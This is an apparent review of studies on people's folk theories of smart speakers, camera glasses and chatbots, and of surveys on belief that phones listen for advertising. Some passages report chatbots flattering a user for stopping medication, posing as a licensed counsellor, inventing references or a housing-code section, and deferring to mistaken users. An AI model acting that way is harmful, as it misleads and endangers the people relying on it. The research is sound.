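| Turning on a smart light bulb | The speaker talks directly to the bulb (5 of 6) | The request goes through the speaker company's servers and then the bulb company's |

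One user described the speaker as a small brain, which was partly accurate for owners who later used Amazon's option, since withdrawn, to process commands on the device. About half thought the speaker also stored their data, and people who believe this may assume that throwing it away disposes of their recordings.

None of the participants who used outside services or smart bulbs mentioned that companies such as Uber or Philips might have access to their data or pass it on. All 17 worried about unwanted listening, but they usually suspected hackers, government agencies or data brokers, and rarely Amazon or Google. One Google Home owner saw ads on their Android phone related to questions they had asked the speaker. They took the ads as proof of "that element of the device listening", although they had asked the questions on purpose.

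Zeng and colleagues asked their participants to draw their smart homes. A man with a background in computing drew an accurate network diagram, with the smart devices separated from his other computers. A biologist drew a line from each device to its phone app. A professor drew the layout of his house and marked where the devices were, but didn't show how they communicated. Participants who understood the technology better worried about unencrypted traffic, while the others worried about weak passwords and open Wi-Fi, dangers they could have learned about from using an ordinary computer.

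### Worries about housemates

For *Amazon vs. My Brother* (2020), Huang, Obada-Obieh and Beznosov interviewed 26 Canadian adults in 21 households about the smart speakers they shared. Their laboratory at the University of British Columbia, LERSSE, reports that participants worried mainly about housemates seeing their personal information and about people using the device without permission. They feared that someone might order goods, overhear a private conversation or look through their calendar.

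According to UBC's *Hey Google, are my housemates using my smart speaker?*, participants' fears also depended on how well they understood the devices. Those who knew them well worried about technical failures, such as a speaker mistaking one person's voice for another's and reading out the wrong person's information. Those with only a basic understanding focused on what their housemates might do. One man feared that a relative would redial a number he had called, but his speaker had no redial feature.

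He was wrong about the feature, but housemates can be a real threat. One user in Lau and colleagues' study checked the audio log to hear what house sitters had been asking, and called this "a little voyeuristic". Yet none of Abdi and colleagues' 17 participants named the people they lived with as a threat, although a few worried that family or neighbours might overhear the code that authorises a purchase. The simplest explanation for the difference is that Huang and colleagues recruited people who shared a speaker and asked about the people they shared it with, while Abdi and colleagues asked more generally who might want to exploit the device.

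### Mute buttons and power plugs

Eleven of Lau and colleagues' 17 users knew that their speaker had a button to switch off the microphones, but only two used it, and one of those did so mainly to stop a child playing with the speaker. Two others assumed that the button silenced the speaker's voice, as "mute" does on a television remote. Four users objected that walking over to press a button defeats the purpose of a hands-free device.

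When asked how they would stop the speaker from listening, nine interviewees first thought of unplugging it. One preferred the plug "because I understand how electricity works" but didn't know what the mute button did "behind the scenes". Amazon says the button cuts power to the microphones, which would make it as effective as unplugging the speaker. But owners have to take Amazon's word for that, while they can see for themselves that the speaker is unplugged.

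Users of the audio log mostly treated it as entertainment. Fifteen of the 17 knew about it, but only one had deleted anything for privacy reasons. Another kept the recordings because they enjoyed hearing their children's voices. But several people wanted more control, including a mode like a web browser's private mode that they could turn on before asking an awkward question.

*Unplug, Mute, Avoid* (Alorini, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 Saudi users in 2024, who filled in diaries and maps of their homes before being interviewed. Privacy played a larger part in their daily lives than in those of the Michigan users, none of whom had mentioned it when explaining where they put their speakers. Many of the Saudi users muted or unplugged the speaker for private conversations, and some kept it in a bedroom so that guests could not use it. Seven years of news about recordings could explain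 the difference, as could Saudi norms about guests and family honour.

The interview method may also have prompted participants to mention eavesdropping. Alorini and colleagues gave them written scenarios, including one in which a phone recommended products after a nearby conversation, although nobody had searched for them online. One participant replied that this had happened to his household many times and that they now turned the assistant off for private talks. He believed in the eavesdropping strongly enough to act on it, but it is impossible to know whether he would have mentioned it without the scenario.

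When Amazon withdrew local processing in 2025, it said it was concentrating on the "privacy tools and controls that our customers use most" (Paul, 2025, *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon*). But in interviews, Lau and colleagues found that people neglected privacy controls partly because the controls were awkward or misunderstood, so low use is poor evidence that customers don't want them.

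### How much a small sample can tell

Interviews are good for learning what a theory contains and how its parts fit together. Asked whether the speaker records everything, one owner might say no because of the storage it would need, and another because of the log. A yes-or-no question would not distinguish between them, though new information would affect them differently. Abdi and colleagues stopped hearing new themes after about ten interviews, so their 17 interviews were probably enough to collect most of the theories held by people like their participants.

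These interviews cannot show how common each theory is. Even if the 13 people who described how the assistant fetched the weather had been a random sample, the fact that 10 of them thought the speaker did the work itself would be consistent with a true share from 46% to 95%. Neither study recruited at random. Abdi and colleagues chose people to cover a range of ages and uses, and Zeng and colleagues advertised partly in online groups for smart-home enthusiasts.

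People may also invent a theory because someone asks them for one. Thirteen of Abdi and colleagues' participants said they had never thought about how buying things by voice works, then described it by analogy with ordinary online shopping. Kempton's Bill similarly came up with a new theory about his parents' furnace, and later forgot it. An explanation made up on the spot may have little influence on what people do at home.

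### Language models and wearable recorders

Amazon and Google have since rebuilt their home assistants around large language models, but there appear to be no published interviews with households that use Alexa+ or Gemini for Home. Researchers are still interviewing voice assistant users more generally. *Privacy by Voice* (Sabir, S.B. et al., 2026), for instance, reports interviews with 21 users about how a device without a screen should ask for consent to share voice data. The older interviews may well misrepresent what people now think about assistants that can hold a conversation and remember it.

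People will probably have more reason to worry about what voice assistants reveal to housemates. Warin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Alexa, Do Not Say That in Front of my Boss!*, give the example of someone who avoids a party by claiming to have other plans, only for an assistant to mention, unprompted, that their calendar is empty. They surveyed 944 people in Germany and Singapore and found that participants wanted the speaker to reveal less when they had a reason to lie. The man who feared the redial button was wrong about his speaker in 2020, but a similar fear would be harder to dismiss with an assistant that has a memory and can act unprompted.

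Wearable devices have made bystanders' theories matter as much as owners'. For *SpeechLess* (2026), eight people wore Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which have a camera and a voice assistant, for a week. Five reported that people around them wrongly thought they were recording. The glasses have a light that shows when the camera is on, but strangers have to notice it. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) summarises interviews in which 15 wearers of camera glasses said that glare, distance and crowds could hide the light, and that people unfamiliar with the glasses might not know what it meant. All of this evidence comes from wearers, and nobody asked the bystanders what they thought was happening.

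Few interviews with owners of newer AI gadgets exist, and the people interviewed are unusual. The nine early adopters in *Beyond the Hype* (2025), who used products such as the Humane AI Pin and the Rabbit R1, were all men, and they had to still own the device or subscribe to the service to take part. *VisionClaw* (2026) studied daily use of an always-on assistant in smart glasses worn by four of its own researchers, partly to keep the privacy problems of continuous recording within the team.

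Online comments come from a wider public, although many commenters have never used the product. *Black Mirror?* (Ma, Govers and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,053 comments in English and Chinese about the Looki L1, a wearable camera that went on sale in August 2025. The camera needs no wake word and saves short clips whenever it detects a meaningful change in the wearer's surroundings or activity. AI software then turns the clips into a daily summary and an archive that the wearer can search by asking questions. The belief that "it only records when I ask it to" is false of this device. The argument that nobody could find the interesting moments in so much material also looks much weaker when a consumer gadget does this for its owner.

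Some commenters sounded like the resigned owners of 2017, writing that "they already have everything". Others asked whether it was legal to record people in public without their consent. Ma and colleagues also found concern about what AI might infer from a recording, including people's intentions, which hardly comes up in the smart-speaker interviews. English-speaking commenters often imagined using the archive to win arguments with partners or friends who denied having said something. Chinese-speaking commenters more often expected employers to use such devices to watch their workers.

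## Interviews and focus groups with chatbot users

Smart speaker owners mostly wonder what the device hears, but chatbot users usually type their words in deliberately, so they wonder where the answers come from. *Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) analyses focus groups in which laypeople tried to explain this. Participants had theories about the sources and mechanisms behind a chatbot's knowledge, about its characteristics, and about what they could expect from it.

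Participants built these theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own use, and comparing the chatbot with familiar objects. The theories then shaped how they used it. For instance, someone who compares a chatbot to a search engine is likely to type a few keywords, while someone who compares it to a colleague will probably explain the background first.

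Technical terms can mislead people. "Machine learning" sounds continuous, although a chatbot's weights stay fixed during ordinary use. People without technical terms tend to borrow human ones. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) interviewed people in the United States and India who used chatbots for news. CNTI reports in *Where Information Comes From* that they lacked a clear vocabulary for how a chatbot processes information, so they used words for human activities, such as "thinking". Their wording is weak evidence that they believed the chatbot had a mind, since Kempton's Michigan farmer called the heating "she" and still had the theory of thermostats that engineers accept.

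According to CNTI's *About This Study*, interviewers asked participants to talk through their actions while using a chatbot, because people's own reports of their information habits are unreliable. For example, an interviewer might see someone ignore every link, a habit that person might not mention, or even know about, when asked whether she checks sources.

### Looking answers up and making them up

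*"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) describes three mental models of how ChatGPT produces a reply: magic, a "super searcher" and a "stochastic parrot". The free version of ChatGPT could not search the web in 2023, so its users who pictured a super searcher were wrong about where the answers came from.

The same belief is now partly true. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) reports tests of five commercial models with and without their makers' search tools. Some questions covered established knowledge that the models should already have, and others covered specific facts from news published on 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training data ended. When search was available, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast used it on 90% to 92% of the news questions but on only 2 of the 200 questions about established knowledge. They got 83% of the news questions right.

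Someone who sees a chatbot search for last night's football score could reasonably conclude that it looks everything up, when it would answer almost every textbook question without searching. Whether it searched also depended partly on how the question was worded, which makes the rule even harder to learn from experience. Newer models may search more readily, but users would still have to notice when a reply came without a search.

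*Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (2025) found that participants could picture the chatbot's source as a loose mass of text and as a structured database at the same time. These pictures contradict each other if they describe a single source, but a chatbot that sometimes searches does draw on more than one. Participants were unsure what the system could do and worried about both real and imagined limitations. They compensated by using ordinary web search alongside the chatbot, which was sensible whether or not their theories were right.

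The researchers also tried showing users more of how the system worked. Users found its behaviour less jarring but were less satisfied with it, and the added information helped them interpret the system only if their mental models were already fairly complete. Correcting folk theories with a better interface may therefore be difficult, because the people who most need an explanation may get the least from it.

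Programmers can also misjudge what a chatbot does. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found evidence that some users had misplaced expectations about whether the chatbot could access the web, run code or produce anything other than text. If a programmer wrongly believes that the chatbot has run her program, she will take "this works" as a test result when it is only a prediction.

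CNTI's interviewees took links to sources as an assurance of accuracy. But a link helps only if someone opens it and can judge what they find. Almost none of the interviewees could explain how they decided whether a source was credible, beyond saying that some news outlets have a political slant.

### What people think a chatbot remembers

Chatbots with a memory feature rely on stored notes about the user. Some people interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) thought instead that the company remembers them by training the model on their chats. One participant suggested that the feature might work by "taking past chat data, re-labeling it" and feeding it back into the model.

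People with this theory feared that the model would permanently absorb personal or confidential information and might reveal it to other users. They were wrong about the memory feature, but a later model trained on logged conversations could repeat parts of them to others. The interviewers for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* explained this risk to participants and asked whether it changed what they would share. The participants were pessimistic about keeping their privacy while using chatbots because they felt that "you can't have it both ways".

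So the fear is reasonable, but people attach it to the wrong feature and may therefore change the wrong setting. Someone who switches off memory may think she has also stopped the company from training on her chats, when that may require a separate opt-out. Another user might reject a useful memory feature to avoid a risk that comes from training.

### Where people think their data goes

Chatbots can pass requests to other services, such as a hotel-booking site, so users have more companies to keep track of. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 American adults aged 18 to 62. Each tried to book a New York hotel with Google's Gemini, which used Google's own hotel service, and with ChatGPT, which used a plugin from the travel company Expedia. The researchers supplied fake personal details and stopped everyone before the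 booking went through. Participants then drew a diagram of where their information had gone.

The drawings of Gemini showed four mental models:

| Role of the chatbot | Path of the data | People | What it led them to fear or ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key player | User, Gemini, Google | 4 | Trust in Google did not extend to Gemini. One man assumed that Google's own database was safer |
| Medium | User, Gemini, Google, hotel service | 4 | Trust in Google did extend to Gemini, though one woman saw giving it her card number as the riskiest step |
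| Representation | User, Google (with Gemini as part of it), sometimes the hotel service | 4 | People judged Gemini as they judged Google. One refused to give payment details and another was fairly relaxed about it |
| Agent | User, Gemini, hotel service | 9 | Google did not appear in the path at all |

For ChatGPT, all 21 people drew the agent model. They showed their data going to ChatGPT and then to Expedia, but left out OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT and receives the conversation. The smart-speaker users whom Abdi and colleagues interviewed made the opposite mistake, remembering Amazon or Google but forgetting Spotify or Uber. Wang and colleagues note that participants had noticed Expedia's logo on the screen. People may draw the companies whose names they see, and a speaker without a screen seldom shows any.

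Twenty of the 21 participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, compared with five about ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues suggest that people worried less about ChatGPT because their mental model of it was simpler and more consistent. But of the nine people who drew the agent model for both products, eight worried about Gemini and only three about ChatGPT. Since they had the same theory of both, something else must explain most of the difference.

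Google's reputation may explain why participants saw Gemini and ChatGPT differently. One participant reasoned that Google must be storing people's data to "sell us more stuff", because it had released its AI without any clear way to make money from it. Another possible explanation is the task. Gemini appeared to complete the booking itself, while ChatGPT gave people a link to finish on Expedia, a site many of them already knew. Six participants thought ChatGPT didn't need a privacy notice because it hadn't asked them for anything sensitive.

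Some people's decisions hardly depended on how they thought the system worked. One man, who worked in sales, said he would give a chatbot his financial information "if I knew that people in masses were doing it". He took other people's behaviour as evidence of safety, so a better diagram of the data flow might not have changed his mind.

### Errors that look like intentions

When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, people have to use their theories to explain what happened. For *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) had 20 people use ChatGPT 3.5, an early version, until they experienced replies that made no sense, and then interviewed them. Participants who had studied computer science or had used language models a lot treated the nonsense as an error, while novices thought the system was acting on its own.

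ChatGPT's nonsensical replies abruptly changed how participants saw it. They had found it polite and soothing, but now saw it as either an unfamiliar "alien" or something human-like and possibly hostile to humanity. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, interpret this as a problem with the user's mental model. In their view, a person who already has the category "error" can classify a strange reply as one and carry on, while a novice lacks that category.

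Experience probably does teach people this, but Rapp and colleagues' interviews can't rule out that people who find chatbots eerie stop using them, leaving a calmer group of experienced users. The same explanation could apply to Blair's finding in *Beyond the Interface* that participants more familiar with chatbots tended to use them more like tools. Blair's participants did not generally think of a chatbot as a conversational partner, and human-like features, especially voices, made them uncomfortable. Designers who add a warm voice to make a chatbot more likeable may put such users off.

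Many people use both statistical and mental terms to describe chatbots. For *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 frequent users of language models, aged 18 to 29, about manipulative replies. Each participant read 11 short scenarios, each with a manipulative and a neutral reply to the same request. In one scenario, the chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication. In others, it posed as a licensed counsellor or made up academic references. The researchers did not tell participants in advance that one reply in each pair was manipulative.

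Some participants thought the chatbot was trying to persuade the user, and others insisted that it only predicted text. A third group said it had no inner states but still described its replies in ways that implied care, desire or disappointment. One participant used the technical term for producing false content but also gave the model a motive, saying of the made-up references that it was "hallucinating... making things up to look authoritative".

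Shi and colleagues suggest that either theory can leave people open to manipulation. People who see intentions in the chatbot may trust it as they would a person, while those who see only statistics may overlook subtle steering. The second point fits the finding that people who rated their knowledge of AI highly were not consistently better at spotting manipulation. Participants had little trouble with obvious cases, and 31 of the 34 noticed when the chatbot pushed particular products. Only 17 noticed excessive flattery, perhaps because they expected a chatbot to be nice.

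### Whom people blame

Shi and colleagues also asked who was responsible for the manipulation. For the fake counsellor, 22 participants blamed the company, eight blamed the model, two blamed the user and two blamed nobody. For the made-up references, 13 blamed the model and 11 blamed the company. Six blamed the user for falling for flattery, and one participant said such users "just blindly trust" the chatbot.

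The researchers argue that people's theories of chatbots shape whom they blame. Someone who thinks a company designed the chatbot to flatter will hold the company responsible, while someone who thinks the chatbot acted by itself may not. This is plausible, but the same participants changed their answers from one scenario to the next, so their general theory of chatbots cannot fully explain whom they blamed. A false licence number looks like something a person decided on, while a false reference looks more like a malfunction.

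People can blame the model without believing that it has a mind. One participant who blamed it said that "the model itself might have bias", and another attributed the behaviour to "the LLM's nature to respond to input". Someone who thinks of the chatbot as statistical software could make either remark. A regulator who hears that people blame "the AI" should therefore not assume that they think it has bad intentions.

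Disclaimers made blame harder to assign. One participant held both the model and the company responsible but felt that a warning about possible errors put the company in "a grey area". Another said, "I don't know who to blame - it just feels wrong". Participants were responding to prepared conversations with nothing at stake, and people might assign blame differently after losing money or following bad medical advice.

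In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied how people perceive false or misleading answers from ChatGPT. They call these answers "banal deception", meaning deception that is an ordinary part of using a technology, and place it in a wider system that covers more than the technical side of AI. This approach is useful because it does not depend on what, if anything, the chatbot intended. A confident false statement can mislead readers whether they think of the chatbot as a liar or a text predictor.

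### One wrong answer and three theories

In *Error Imaginations*, Knor deals with the "believable-sounding but incorrect responses" that people may get when they use chatbots to look for political information. These errors are easier to miss than obvious nonsense. They can also occur in answers to any practical question, and how a person responds to them depends a good deal on her theory of the chatbot.

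Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how much notice her landlord must give before raising the rent. The chatbot answers 30 days, without any sign of doubt, and cites a section of the housing code. The correct answer is 60 days, and the chatbot made up the section number without running a search.

If the tenant thinks the chatbot is a database, she will assume that the answer comes from a stored record and that the section number shows where to find it. She may well start paying the higher rent a month early. When a neighbour tells her the correct figure, she is likely to decide that one entry was out of date and keep trusting the others. She might also ask the chatbot for its source, as she reasonably could with a database. A participant in Shi and colleagues' study tried this with ChatGPT after a link failed to match its content, and warned that "it will name a wrong one".

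If she instead thinks of the chatbot as autocomplete, she expects a figure that sounds right but may be wrong, so she checks the housing agency's website before she replies to the landlord. The mistake doesn't surprise her, and next time she may reword the question or tell the chatbot to search. But she might also dismiss a correct answer, or never think of asking the chatbot to draft a letter to the landlord, which it would probably do well. She may also see no point in complaining to the company, because she regards errors as normal for such software, even though the company had some control over how certain it sounded.

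A tenant who thinks of the chatbot as a mind will probably take its confidence for knowledge, as she would with a friend who had studied law. When she learns that the correct figure is 60 days, not the 30 it gave her, she may feel that it lied or couldn't be bothered to check. She tells it about the mistake, and it apologises and changes its answer to 60. This doesn't change the chatbot's weights, so the next tenant who asks may get the same wrong answer, though it is natural to conclude that the chatbot has learned from the correction. Chatbots also tend to defer to users who are mistaken, so this one might have apologised just as readily if 30 days had been correct.

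Chatbot users seem to respond well to apologies. Ammari and colleagues studied 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates had exchanged with ChatGPT between December 2022 and January 2024. An apology from ChatGPT was the strongest predictor that a student would use it more the following week, ahead of success at any kind of task. Students who had to keep rewording their requests or asking for clarification were more likely to stop using it. The researchers think students find it rewarding when the chatbot admits a failure and helps to fix it.

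A simpler possibility is that the apologies partly identify students who were already putting more effort into the conversation, since ChatGPT usually apologises after a student has noticed a mistake and objected. Students also don't have to believe that ChatGPT is sorry to be affected by an apology. Ammari and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people apply social rules to computers without deciding to, so even a student who firmly believes ChatGPT is just autocomplete might soften when it apologises.

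The tenant could find the correct figure under any of the three theories. She could read the record herself in the housing code, check the agency's website because she distrusts predicted text, or ask someone else, as people often do after getting legal advice from a friend. The autocomplete theory gives her a reason to check before anything goes wrong. Under the other two, she needs something else to make her doubt the answer, such as a neighbour who knows the law.

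## Surveys of the belief that devices listen for advertising

In surveys, the share of people who believe their devices listen to them for advertising ranges from about 15% to 72%, depending on the country and the question. Nobody has found good evidence that the belief is true, so a high figure shows only that it is common.

For *My phone must be listening!* (2025), Segijn, Strycharz and colleagues surveyed 886 adults who used a smartphone daily: 300 in the United States, 293 in the Netherlands and 293 in Poland. Survey companies recruited them online in spring 2023, using quotas based on each country's population. Without using the word "surveillance", the researchers told respondents only that, "coincidental or not", people sometimes receive an ad for something they recently talked about offline. When asked whether this had ever happened to them, 78% of the Americans, 67% of the Dutch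 and 53% of the Poles said it had.

### Open and closed questions

People who had seen a conversation-related ad then explained in their own words how they thought it worked. The others imagined receiving one and did the same. On the next page, everyone rated a list of ready-made explanations. One was that a phone or other device had been listening to the conversation, which 72% of the Americans, 55.8% of the Dutch and 57.1% of the Poles rated at least somewhat likely.

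Far fewer had suggested it themselves. The table's percentages are the shares of people who had seen such an ad and gave that explanation unprompted. The scores are the average ratings, out of 7, from everyone surveyed in the country.

| Explanation | United States | Netherlands | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| A device was listening | 47.2%; 4.69 | 20.2%; 4.02 | 27.6%; 4.23 |
| The conversation made the ad stand out | 2.1%; 5.04 | 2.4%; 4.58 | 0%; 4.12 |
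| Coincidence | 9.0%; 3.81 | 10.1%; 3.84 | 4.1%; 3.51 |
| Online data about the person | 21%; 4.99 for interests, 4.98 for past activity | 11.9%; 4.79 and 4.97 | 10.6%; 4.26 and 4.58 |

Among all respondents, including those who had not seen such an ad or were not sure whether they had, about 43% of the Americans, 15% of the Dutch and 22% of the Poles named eavesdropping in their own words. Nearly four times as many Dutch respondents therefore expressed the belief when answering the closed question as when answering the open one.

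The open question misses some believers. Among people who had seen such an ad, 20% of the Americans, 36% of the Dutch and 42% of the Poles gave an answer that contained no explanation. Many described talking about something and then seeing an ad for it, and most of these stories implied that a device had listened. If all the answers without an explanation came from believers, the share of believers would rise to 67% in the United States, 57% in the Netherlands and 69% in Poland. These figures are too high, because some of these people wrote that they did not think devices listen. But they suggest that Americans' large lead on the open question may be partly due to Poles more often leaving the belief implied.

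The closed question has the opposite problem, since it offers people theories they might never have thought of. Americans gave their highest rating to the idea that the conversation made the ad stand out, which psychologists call priming, but hardly anyone had suggested it on the previous page of the survey. A high rating shows that people find an explanation plausible when they read it, but they may not have believed it beforehand. Eavesdropping was the most common explanation in all three countries when people who had seen such ads answered in their own words, and most people also accepted it when they saw it on a list.

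Americans also rated both explanations based on online data above eavesdropping. Averages can't show which explanations each person accepted, but with 72% accepting eavesdropping, many people probably accepted several at once, which they can do without contradiction. For example, a phone could overhear a conversation about tents, an advertiser could already know that the phone's owner goes camping, and the conversation could make the ad easier to notice. Of the explanations listed, only coincidence conflicts with eavesdropping, and it got the lowest rating in every country.

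The belief that phones listen for advertising is hard to dislodge. Someone can learn how much data brokers know about her, accept all of it, and still think her phone listens. In *More Than Just Data*, Abu Dayeh, Al Attiyah and colleagues surveyed 35 people, 63% of whom thought companies use audio to target ads. Technical and legal explanations had little effect on these beliefs, which were more persistent among people who distrusted voice assistants. The sample is too small to show much about how common the belief is, but the result fits the idea that people keep the old explanation when they accept new ones.

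Of the people who mentioned eavesdropping to Segijn and colleagues, some were certain that their phones listened, some had doubts, and a few called it a possible conspiracy theory. Other people gave "artificial intelligence" or an algorithm as the explanation without saying where its information came from. Such answers could come from people who believe in eavesdropping, blame online tracking or have no particular theory.

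### Who believes it

In each country, people who had seen an ad related to a conversation scored about a point higher on belief in eavesdropping than people who had not. Segijn and colleagues also measured the correlation (*r*) between this belief and several other factors. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Factor | United States | Netherlands | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
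| Conspiracy mentality | .38 | .37 | .28 |
| How often they had noticed such ads in the past year | .32 | .21 | .31 |
| How often they had heard of it happening to others | .34 | .18 | .23 |
| Time between the conversation and the ad | −.23 | −.18 | −.20 |
| Tech-savviness (not statistically significant) | .10 | .08 | .00 |

These are modest relationships. Even the strongest, .38, means that conspiracy mentality accounts for only about 14% of the variation in Americans' ratings.

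Seeing many such ads soon after conversations could lead a person to suspect that their phone is listening. But someone who already suspects this will probably notice more matches and best remember the ads that appeared quickly. Segijn and colleagues questioned each person only once, so they can't tell whether the suspicion or the noticed ads came first. Stories from other people may matter as much as personal experience. Segijn started this research after repeatedly hearing such stories from students and colleagues, according to the University of Minnesota's *The Silent Eavesdropper*. In a 2024 article from the same project, few people said they had heard about the phenomenon through the news.

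Conspiracy mentality is a general tendency to believe in conspiracy theories, but the scale used to measure it also includes some fairly reasonable opinions, such as "I think organizations closely monitor all citizens". Someone could agree with that after reading about data brokers. In Poland, people with higher scores were also slightly more likely to accept the explanations based on online data, which are often correct. For them, the scale may have measured a general wariness of surveillance. Americans with higher scores were not more likely to accept those explanations, but they were more likely to reject coincidence as an explanation. These correlations don't justify concluding that people who believe in eavesdropping are mostly conspiracy theorists.

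The lack of a link with tech-savviness is also less informative than it looks, because the questions covered enthusiasm and confidence, such as whether people love exploring all the features of a gadget. A person can enjoy gadgets without knowing how advertisers choose whom to target.

Segijn and colleagues had planned to test knowledge of algorithms more directly. They asked people to mark four statements as true or false, including the true statement that a website can collect information about visitors who have not registered. A software engineer would mark it true, but so would someone who assumes that every device spies on everybody. The researchers dropped the measure because it could not distinguish understanding from suspicion. A better quiz would include some false statements that a suspicious person is likely to accept, such as the claim that any website can read the text messages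 on a visitor's phone.

Segijn and colleagues suggest that Europeans may be less inclined to believe in eavesdropping because they expect their privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, to prevent it. Americans also reported seeing more of these ads, but that explains only part of the gap. Among people who had seen one, the average rating was still 4.97 in the United States, compared with 4.41 in the Netherlands and 4.64 in Poland. A different company recruited respondents in each country, and the companies' panels may differ in ways that quotas for age or sex don't correct.

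### The same belief in other polls

Consumer Reports' *Is your smartphone secretly listening to you* describes a nationally representative phone survey of 1,006 American adults in May 2019, which found that 43% of smartphone owners believed their phone was recording conversations without permission. This figure can't be compared directly with the 72% of Americans that Segijn and colleagues reported in 2023, because they asked how likely it was that listening explained an ad that had already matched a conversation. Someone who finds that "somewhat likely" may not say she believes her phone is recording her. The 2023 sample also came from an online panel.

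Answers in one British poll varied with the question asked. In YouGov's *Three in five smartphone owners say it’s likely that their device is actively listening*, 61% of smartphone owners thought it very or fairly likely that their phone listened to them without being prompted. But only 22% of Britons attributed ads that people had seen after talking about a product to a listening device, while 39% attributed them to browsing history or other personal data.

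The two figures are compatible. A person can think that a phone probably listens and still consider browsing history the better explanation for a particular ad. A third of Britons had not noticed such an ad, so they had no ad to explain. The first question, as YouGov reports it, also doesn't mention advertising. Among owners of smart home devices, 70% thought it likely that the device listened unprompted, but some of them may just have known that a speaker has to monitor sound to detect its wake word. Only 35% of laptop owners thought the same of their laptops, although laptops have microphones too. People seldom talk to a laptop, which may be why fewer of them suspect it of listening.

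News reports of the poll differ on which group the percentages describe. VideoWeek, which dates the poll to June 2021, reports that 34% of those who had noticed such an ad blamed a listening device. This matches YouGov's figure of 22% of all Britons, since 66% had noticed one and 34% of 66% is about 22%. The Independent's *Most smartphone users think their device is listening to their conversations* mistakenly gives 22% as the share among those who had noticed an ad, which would mean that only about 15% of Britons held the belief.

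Young people were much more suspicious. Among people aged 18 to 24, 34% blamed a listening device for such ads, compared with 9% of people aged 55 and over. Younger people were more likely to have noticed such an ad, but that can't explain the whole difference. Among those who had noticed one, 46% of the younger group blamed listening, compared with about 17% of the older group. Growing up with smartphones does not seem to make people less likely to hold the belief.

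### Speaker owners and their own recordings

Most survey questions are about listening in the abstract. In *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*, Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues (2019) instead asked people about recordings their own speakers had made. In February 2019 they recruited 116 American owners of Amazon and Google speakers, who installed a browser extension. The extension fetched the list of recordings from the owner's account, picked five at random and played them during the survey. The researchers never had access to the recordings.

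Only 48.3% of the owners knew that the companies kept recordings indefinitely, which was the default at the time. Another 41.4% thought the companies kept them temporarily, 4.3% thought they did not keep them, and the rest were unsure. About half of these owners therefore underestimated what the companies stored or didn't know, though the usual worry about public beliefs is that people are too suspicious.

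Most (56%) did not know they could look through their recordings on the company's website. Awareness was much higher among the 17 users Lau and colleagues interviewed, though the questions were not identical.

More than 10% of the recordings that participants heard were unintended recordings of noise, a television or someone not addressing the device. This figure excludes recordings that the assistant had already identified as mistakes, so the true share was probably higher. Some participants were upset by what they heard, especially children's voices. "I was kind of shocked to hear my son's voice in the recording," one wrote.

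Malkin and colleagues asked participants whether they had ever had privacy concerns about their speaker, and 71.7% said no. The others often mentioned accidental activations or a general fear of constant listening. Only two people raised the possibility that recordings of them had been used to personalise ads. One described talking about things "without using Alexa" and then seeing them in Amazon's recommendations.

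Two out of 116 is a much smaller share than the 70% of British smart home owners who thought that their device probably listened. Part of the reason is that Malkin and colleagues asked about worries, and people can believe something without worrying about it. The study's participants had also been willing to install a stranger's software to take part, which one called a "bigger leap of trust" than owning a Google speaker. Even so, the comparison suggests that many people who agree with the eavesdropping theory in a poll would not bring it up themselves.

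Owners still objected to advertising when the survey raised it. For 74% of the recordings, they found it acceptable for the company to use the recording to improve the assistant. They found it unacceptable to use the recording for the company's own promotional offers in 48.7% of cases, and for other companies' offers in 64.6%. They answered similarly about written transcripts. Iqbal and colleagues later found that Amazon did use requests to Alexa to target ads, so many owners may have been unaware of a practice they would have opposed.

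### How many matches to expect by chance

Polls about seeing ads related to a conversation are easy to mistake for polls about eavesdropping. LocalCircles' *2 in 3 citizens surveyed confirm seeing advertisements based on their private voice conversations* (2026) reports that 67% of 12,960 people in India had seen such ads in the past 12 months. Although the headline describes the ads as "based on" the conversations, the poll asked whether people had talked to someone on the phone about a product and later seen ads for it. Someone who thought this was a coincidence could truthfully answer yes, so the 67% is not an estimate of how many Indians believe that phones listen. It is comparable to the 53% to 78% of people who told Segijn and colleagues that they had seen such an ad.

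The LocalCircles sample was also not random. Only registered members of its website, where people complain about companies and public services, could take part, and 65% of respondents were men. The site had already received many complaints about such ads, so people with an experience to report may have been more willing to answer.

The figure was 53% four years earlier. Firstpost's *Half of Indian smartphone users are seeing ads based on their personal phone conversations* breaks down that poll's results by frequency. The share who said it "happens all the time" was 28% in both polls, while "several times" rose from 19% to 22% and "a few times" from 6% to 17%. Most of the growth was therefore among people who reported a few such experiences, and they may have become more likely to notice or remember them. In the 2026 poll, even more people, 76%, reported ads that matched something they had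 written in a message, which microphones can't explain.

None of these surveys measured how many ads people saw that were unrelated to anything they had said, so the results can't show whether people see more matches than chance would produce.

Suppose Ana talks about 5 products a day and sees 50 ads a day. There are 2,000 kinds of product, each equally likely to come up in a conversation or an ad. An ad counts as a match if it is for a product she has talked about in the past day.

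- The chance that one ad matches is 5 ÷ 2,000, or 1 in 400.
- She should expect 50 ÷ 400 = 0.125 matches a day, or one every eight days.
- Over a year, that makes about 46 matches.
- The chance of at least one match in 30 days is 1 − (399/400)^1,500, or about 98%.

The highest answer Segijn and colleagues offered for the past year was "more than 5 times". Ana could miss seven out of eight matches and still expect to notice enough to give that answer, even though her phone never listened and advertisers knew nothing about her.

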